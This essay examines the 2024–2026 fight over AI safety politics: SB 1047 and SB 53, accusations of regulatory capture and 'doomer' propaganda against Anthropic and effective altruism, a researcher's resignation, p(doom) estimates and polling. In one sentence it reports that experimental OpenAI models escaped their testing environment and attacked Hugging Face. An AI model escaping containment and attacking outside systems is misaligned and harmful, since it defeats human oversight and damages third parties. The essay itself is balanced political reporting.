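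EA-linked money therefore helped pay for the expertise behind SB 1047, but it does not account for the bill's other supporters. These included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Musk, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, also backed it. Opponents had connections too. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in a start-up belonging to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, though her warning that the bill would damage academic research still deserved an answer.

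Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His message did not mention effective altruism. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether a system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. But he agreed, roughly as the sponsors had argued, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

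### Does talk of doom serve large companies?

LeCun had made a broader charge a year earlier, in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if their "fear-mongering" succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, models that anyone may download and modify. Both men had an interest in such models. LeCun worked for Meta, then the largest American company giving its models away, and Ng invested in start-ups, which build on them.

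SB 1047 is a good test of LeCun and Ng's claim, because large developers had to take positions on an actual text. If the claim were right, they should have welcomed the bill, since it was based on fear of catastrophe.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal rules instead, and feared that engineers would leave California |
| Google | Opposed | Feared damage to AI development in the state |
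| Meta | Opposed | Feared liability for what others did with its open models |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Amodei thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but was not certain |

Two of the three men LeCun named ran companies that opposed the bill, and Meta, his own employer, opposed it too. This is strong evidence against the claim that the largest companies stirred up the fear behind SB 1047 to protect themselves.

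It is weaker evidence about other laws. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured licences for powerful models, and a company can want a licensing system it helps design while opposing a state bill that lets prosecutors sue. Ng's concern about open-source models also still holds, because a start-up too small for SB 1047 to cover might have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing models for fear of lawsuits. Anthropic fits the charge best of the four, because Wiener adopted several of its amendments before Amodei wrote in the bill's favour. But those amendments mostly reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic's rivals.

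### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic alone. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay on his fears about AI, and Sacks replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was chiefly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025). *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sacks's White House colleague Sriram Krishnan said the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry at losing influence.

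The quarrel was largely over SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it before it passed. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard, but Congress had not produced one. He compared the law to labels on food and medicine, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry.

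Amodei replied a week after the accusation that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He slightly overstated the exemption. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about the model. But very few small companies can afford training on that scale, so the law would be a poor way to crush start-ups.

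Sacks had a better argument about state laws in general. If many states write different rules, a start-up must keep track of all of them, and other states don't have to copy California's exemption. A company can also attempt a subtler form of capture by supporting rules that it already follows and that would cost its large rivals more to meet. Anthropic was already publishing safety policies when it backed SB 53, but OpenAI and Google were too, so any advantage over them was small.

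None of this settles what Anthropic's leaders want. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", but that is only one reporter's impression. The same article quotes Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere but thinks worse of the company for it, because it keeps building what they fear.

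### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

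Coxon left two months before his stock was due to vest, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). Giving up shares shortly before a record stock market listing is about the best evidence of sincerity there can be, though sincere people can be wrong about the danger. His case also counts against the theory that Anthropic manufactures alarm for its own benefit, since he was accusing Anthropic.

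Four days later Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. People were already worried because experimental OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code. President Trump responded on 14 September with six posts, reported in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than the Russia investigation, described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". The X account of the Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested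 the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI.

Effective altruism is a strange explanation for this group, because Altman, whom EA directors had supposedly overthrown, was now calling for restraint alongside Amodei. Trump and Sacks also disagreed about the companies' motives. Sacks had long said that Anthropic wanted regulation in order to profit from it, while Trump asked why AI companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump was right about the effect of the rules, the companies were probably not asking for them out of greed.

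Critics on the left doubted Amodei for a different reason. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his proposals "relatively toothless" and found no real sign in mid-September that Anthropic was holding back its own models. Readers can check that objection against what the company does, without deciding what movement Amodei belongs to.

The officials' most serious argument was that the United States was ahead of China in the AI race and would lose its lead if it slowed down. Sacks had said in 2025 that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States. The argument is a good objection to the United States slowing down alone, whether or not the people who want a slowdown are effective altruists. It is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which makes companies publish documents. It also doesn't show that Amodei is indifferent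 to the race, since he had criticised the administration for being too lax about selling advanced chips to China.

The following week, a memo attacking Amodei began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it adds his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, Karnofsky. Both Amodeis deny being effective altruists.

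Karnofsky's marriage is a real tie between Anthropic and the movement's largest funder, and a reporter would be right to mention it. Much of the memo has less to do with Amodei. It dwells on abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without directly linking him to any of them, and it brings in Bankman-Fried. It also accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Effective altruists do try to count a foreigner's life as equal to a compatriot's, and some of them work on the welfare of shrimp. An "America First" politician can reasonably object to that, but treating foreigners as equals does not put them above citizens. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, answers the shrimp line by citing GiveWell's record of directing $1.4 billion to charities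 that should save more than 340,000 lives.

Dislike seems to have played a part too. One official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic staff had asked months earlier about a meeting with Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was hostile too, telling Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous".

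### Who spread the backlash?

Safety advocates soon accused their critics of being the ones running a coordinated campaign. The main evidence came from Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling EA a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine existed before Coxon's resignation, which drew 173 million views, and all spiked after it.

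Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks's podcast, or political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see fear of AI as industry hype.

The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest helped spread the attacks, but weak evidence that they coordinated. Keyword searches for hostile phrases will find hostile accounts, and without a similar collection of posts by safety advocates, nobody can tell whether the pattern is unusual. Hundreds of people who read the same viral thread will also post about it in the same week without being told to. Johnston himself concluded that the charge of running a messaging campaign fits the accusers as well as the accused, and he acknowledged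 that well-funded groups were promoting the AI risk message too.

Johnston has a stake in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Model Republic. The group campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it along with other nonprofits in 2025. It says it takes no money from the companies it monitors or their leaders. Johnston previously worked for two animal and food charities of a kind effective altruists often support, and he has sought funding on Manifund, a grant site with close links to EA. An opponent could include him in a diagram like the Stanford Review's, but these ties don't make his tweet counts less accurate.

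Later reporting found firmer evidence of payment. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays people for clicks. The links belonged to at least two dozen AI campaigns, most of them friendly to the industry, and some of the promoted articles attacked "AI doomers". Few of the posts disclosed any payment, though one named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and Andreessen, in its disclosure. The tracking links are much better evidence of an organised campaign than a spike in tweets, but they do not identify the client behind every campaign, and three of the promoted articles argued for caution.

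Sacks's own connection is less certain. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of Innovation Council Action's three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded. Craft replied that it doesn't fund the group or take part in it, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The overlap is a reason to ask who funds the group, just as Hedley's years at Longview were a reason to ask about Guidelight. But it doesn't show that Sacks directs what the group publishes.

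## What the people so labelled say, and what surveys show

Many effective altruists gave up the name after FTX collapsed. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, treats the change as cosmetic because the ideas endured and six EA-aligned grantmakers gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. Some people inside the movement have a similar complaint. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. It says they do this partly for tactical reasons, because they want organisations and political alliances too large to be tied to "a niche ideology".

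Accusers can fairly cite that post. If people drop a name because it gets in the way of alliances, that isn't evidence that they have changed their minds. Others drop it for less calculated reasons. Someone who works only on AI has little use for a label that also covers malaria nets and shrimp welfare, and Bankman-Fried's fraud disgusted many members.

The Centre for Effective Altruism announced in 2024 that it would go on promoting EA's principles rather than any single cause, but 80,000 Hours decided a year later to concentrate on AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill described some colleagues who see EA as a "legacy movement" that will fade away, and others who want to return to global health and animal welfare. He proposed that EA should instead work on the whole transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people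 do. His list of neglected problems includes AI welfare, persuasion by AI and the concentration of power. This would tie EA more closely to AI but weaken its association with predictions of extinction.

By November 2026 the movement's leaders were defending the name. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the attacks had made people curious about EA. He said it was false that "EA is AI safety", because global health had received much more money for many years. Global health did receive more in the past, but Coefficient budgeted about the same amount for each cause in 2026. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that EA has no leader or spokesperson. As a result, nobody has the authority to say who belongs.

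### Anthropic's founders

According to Curi and Caputo, Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she does not "identify with that terminology", meaning effective altruism (EA). Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps write the constitution for its AI model Claude, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also denied being a member of the movement, including in Vanity Fair.

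But their ties to the movement are extensive. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested, and FTX invested about $500 million the next year. Dario Amodei was among the first 50 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell, who was once married to MacAskill, also signed it early. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Robinson was one of the first five trustees of the body Anthropic created to choose some of its directors.

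Dario Amodei was therefore close to EA, and he once belonged to it if signing the pledge counts as membership. He also shares the movement's concern about AI, as do many people with no connection to it. But he does not identify as an effective altruist, and a reporter who calls him one without mentioning his denial misleads readers. His denial also leaves out a good deal, and Anthropic had reasons to play down the connection because it sells to governments and was preparing to list its shares.

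Torres goes further and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The company's early history partly supports this, but Amazon and Google later invested far more than the EA donors had.

Some of the evidence that ties Amodei to EA also suggests that he did not invent the danger for profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a conversation about AI risk in October 2013 between Amodei, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and others. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. Anyone who calls him both an EA believer and a cynical profiteer has to explain why he held the belief years before he could profit from it.

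Alexander also quotes a New Yorker report that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, later of Guidelight, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body, to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hiring Hedley ties Amodei more closely to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter than donating to the same committee does. Hedley's suggestion also shows that people around Amodei wanted companies to cooperate on safety nine years before he publicly called for a slowdown.

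### Who accepts "doomer"

Liron Shapira cheerfully accepts the word "doomer". He hosts a podcast called Doom Debates and puts his p(doom) at about 50%. Yudkowsky, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025, fits the ordinary meaning even better. But even he is not a fatalist, since he wants an international treaty to stop the most advanced AI development.

Singer rejects the label "doomer", saying that AI can go well and that people should pay attention to its benefits. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that the label made him angry, because his father had died of a disease that became much more curable a few years later, and he wanted AI to speed up such cures. He has also put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Whether that makes him a doomer depends on whether the word includes people who expect a good outcome but see a serious risk of a very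 bad one.

Other people's figures refer to a range of disasters. Those for Kokotajlo, Christiano and Hinton come from Alexander.

| Person | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
| Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 | 50% | "Doom" soon after AI reaches human level |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go very badly |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity |
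| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Yann LeCun | Less than 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |

Christiano's estimate of the chance of "doom" depends heavily on how the word is defined. In a 2023 post he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 20% chance that most people would die in that period. A journalist could accurately quote either figure, depending on whether they were hostile or friendly to him.

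Other people reject the doomer's prediction without concluding that AI is safe. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate but is more afraid that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. That fear could justify strict rules on surveillance or weapons.

### Surveys of researchers and of effective altruists

Concern about extinction appears to be common among AI researchers, not just within EA. In 2024, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. According to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

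The survey has some weaknesses. Its question combines extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey replied, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. The median answer also varied with small changes in wording, from 5% on one version of the question to 10% on another. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, although a funder could not easily influence the answers of 1,580 respondents.

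Even so, the claim that only effective altruists worry is still wrong. If every researcher who declined to answer the 2023 survey thought the risk was zero, a minority of roughly one in 20 of all those invited would still have put it at 10% or more. The true share is probably much higher, since some of those who didn't respond must have been worried too.

Alexander overstates his case when he says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before he left in 2023 to speak freely. His departure is still good evidence of sincerity, because he gave up the affiliation before making his strongest warnings. LeCun, the least worried of the three Turing Award winners, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so if a financial interest is a reason to doubt someone's belief, it is a stronger reason to doubt his than Hinton's.

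Effective altruists disagree about AI. Olvera, a former diplomat who has attended the movement's conferences since 2017, says that many members do not expect disaster and that much of EA has kept quiet during the recent attacks. If so, EA's public statements overrepresent its most alarmed members. Her claim about what members expect rests mainly on personal knowledge, because no survey cited in the dispute gives a p(doom) for the membership as a whole.

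The 2024 EA Survey supports one complaint by White House officials. Nolan and Forlini report that about 70% of its respondents leaned left. They were also 69% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. A conservative can reasonably suspect that such a group has blind spots. But the survey describes people who chose to answer questions about EA. AI safety advocates include many others, such as national security conservatives who favour limits on chip exports.

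### The TESCREAL critique

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in April 2024. The acronym stands for seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians were an early, mostly libertarian branch of that movement. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence very quickly, and modern cosmists want humans and machine minds to spread through space.

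Gebru and Torres trace all these ideologies to eugenics. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member and later president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists kept the goal of a superior humanity but replaced controlled breeding with genetic engineering and other technology. In the 1990s, people who went on to shape the later ideologies, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, took part in the movement's mailing lists. Gebru and Torres argue that old prejudices about race and intelligence also survived, citing among their examples a racist email that Bostrom sent to one of these lists in the 1990s. He apologised for it in 2023.

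They group accelerationists with doomers. They say both camps believe that AGI could bring a utopia of abundance, very long lives and settlements across the galaxy, but disagree about whether it will do so by default or must first be made safe. Andreessen seems to have enjoyed the classification, since he added "TESCREAList" to his Twitter profile. Their accusation is very different from Trump's, because they blame effective altruists for promoting AGI rather than for holding it back.

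Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for. They say developers should build smaller systems with defined uses. They add that the pursuit of AGI already harms low-paid data workers and minorities while its backers talk about the distant future.

Critics have mostly disputed the intellectual history that Gebru and Torres present. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to EA, objected that they treat distinct philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, complained that they leave out the left-wing side of transhumanism. Singer traces EA to his own essay of 54 years ago, which argued that people who would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child should also give money to save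 children far away. That essay does not draw on eugenics. Citing Singer is an awkward way to rebut a charge of eugenics, though, because disability activists have long condemned his view that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn.

Even if the genealogy were right, it would not show whether AI is dangerous. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and scientists who use correlation do not get wrong answers because of him. An idea's history matters when the idea still partly depends on the old premise. It is fair to ask whether a longtermist who counts trillions of future digital people is assuming that some minds are worth more than others. But an engineer can fear that an AI system will copy itself and attack a power grid without assuming this.

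The practical argument does not depend on where AI safety ideas came from either. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, find weaknesses in both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism, and want governments to focus on holding AI's developers and users accountable. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, and say they also take long-term risks seriously.

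### Safety advocates who attack EA

Some of the harshest recent criticism of EA has come from people who are very worried about extinction. Dan Hendrycks argued in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians believe the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, so a strict utilitarian might accept a future in which machines replaced us if they could be happier than people and far more numerous.

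Williams made a related charge in the same magazine two months later, arguing that EA has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wants "humanists" to lead instead. The charge about handing over the future fits some philosophers better than it fits the thousands of members who mainly give to malaria charities, and few effective altruists would say they want humanity to disappear. But the concern about closeness is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's founders and employees may become some of the movement's largest donors.

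Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which publishes AI Frontiers and received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Someone who looked only at grant records would class him as an EA voice, but someone who read his essay would class him as an opponent of EA, and his p(doom) would not settle which he is.

### Public opinion

In September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as Nolan and Forlini reported. People differ over what counts as moderate, so one respondent may have meant a 2% chance and another 40%. Even so, 63% is too large a share for this concern to be confined to a fringe movement.

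Few Americans had heard of EA when researchers last checked carefully, in 2023. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, tested whether people who claimed to recognise the term really did, and found that the share who did was 3%, or about 1% on a stricter test. The president's attacks have surely raised that share since.

Low awareness also makes one favourable poll hard to interpret. Singer cites an Economist article of 1 October 2026 as finding that EA has majority support among people familiar with its tenets. If awareness were still 3%, a poll of 1,400 people would include only about 42 who knew what EA was, with a margin of error of plus or minus 15 percentage points. They would also be unrepresentative, since liking a movement is one reason to know about it. A pollster could instead describe EA to everyone, but then many people would just be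 agreeing that charity should do a lot of good.

The timing of changes in public opinion fits poorly with Sacks's allegation, in November 2025, that a well-funded campaign created the public's fears. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then stayed almost level, at 50% of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Gallup (2026), surveying with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years before they cooled in 2026. Opinion was therefore steady or improving during much of the period in which safety funding grew fastest. Publicity about extinction may have contributed to the jump in 2023, but so may people's first experience of chatbots.

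Nolan and Forlini suggest that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its attacks on EA, but one poll taken afterwards cannot establish an increase. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. Polls with different questions should not be combined to show a trend.

In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found for the Economist that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, while 16% expected entirely or mostly positive effects. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, also found more concern than excitement, and seven in ten people thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. These answers do not make the respondents doomers, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI may never have thought about extinction.

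Some polls come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for this position. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, commissions polls from YouGov, and Rethink Priorities has received Open Philanthropy money. Gallup has run a separate series with a group founded by Eric Schmidt, who pays for AI safety research but also invests in AI. The Pew, Quinnipiac and Bentley-Gallup surveys do not depend on AI safety donors, and they also show that the public is worried, so biased sponsors cannot fully explain the results.

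Polls cannot show that the public is right, because most respondents have no special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape human control. A high level of concern also does not mean that people will vote on the issue. On 10–12 October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation came first, at 22%, followed by presidential leadership at 14% and the economy at 12%. AI had no category of its own, and answers under "other" totalled 2%. Some people who mentioned the economy may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI, but hardly anyone can have named extinction.
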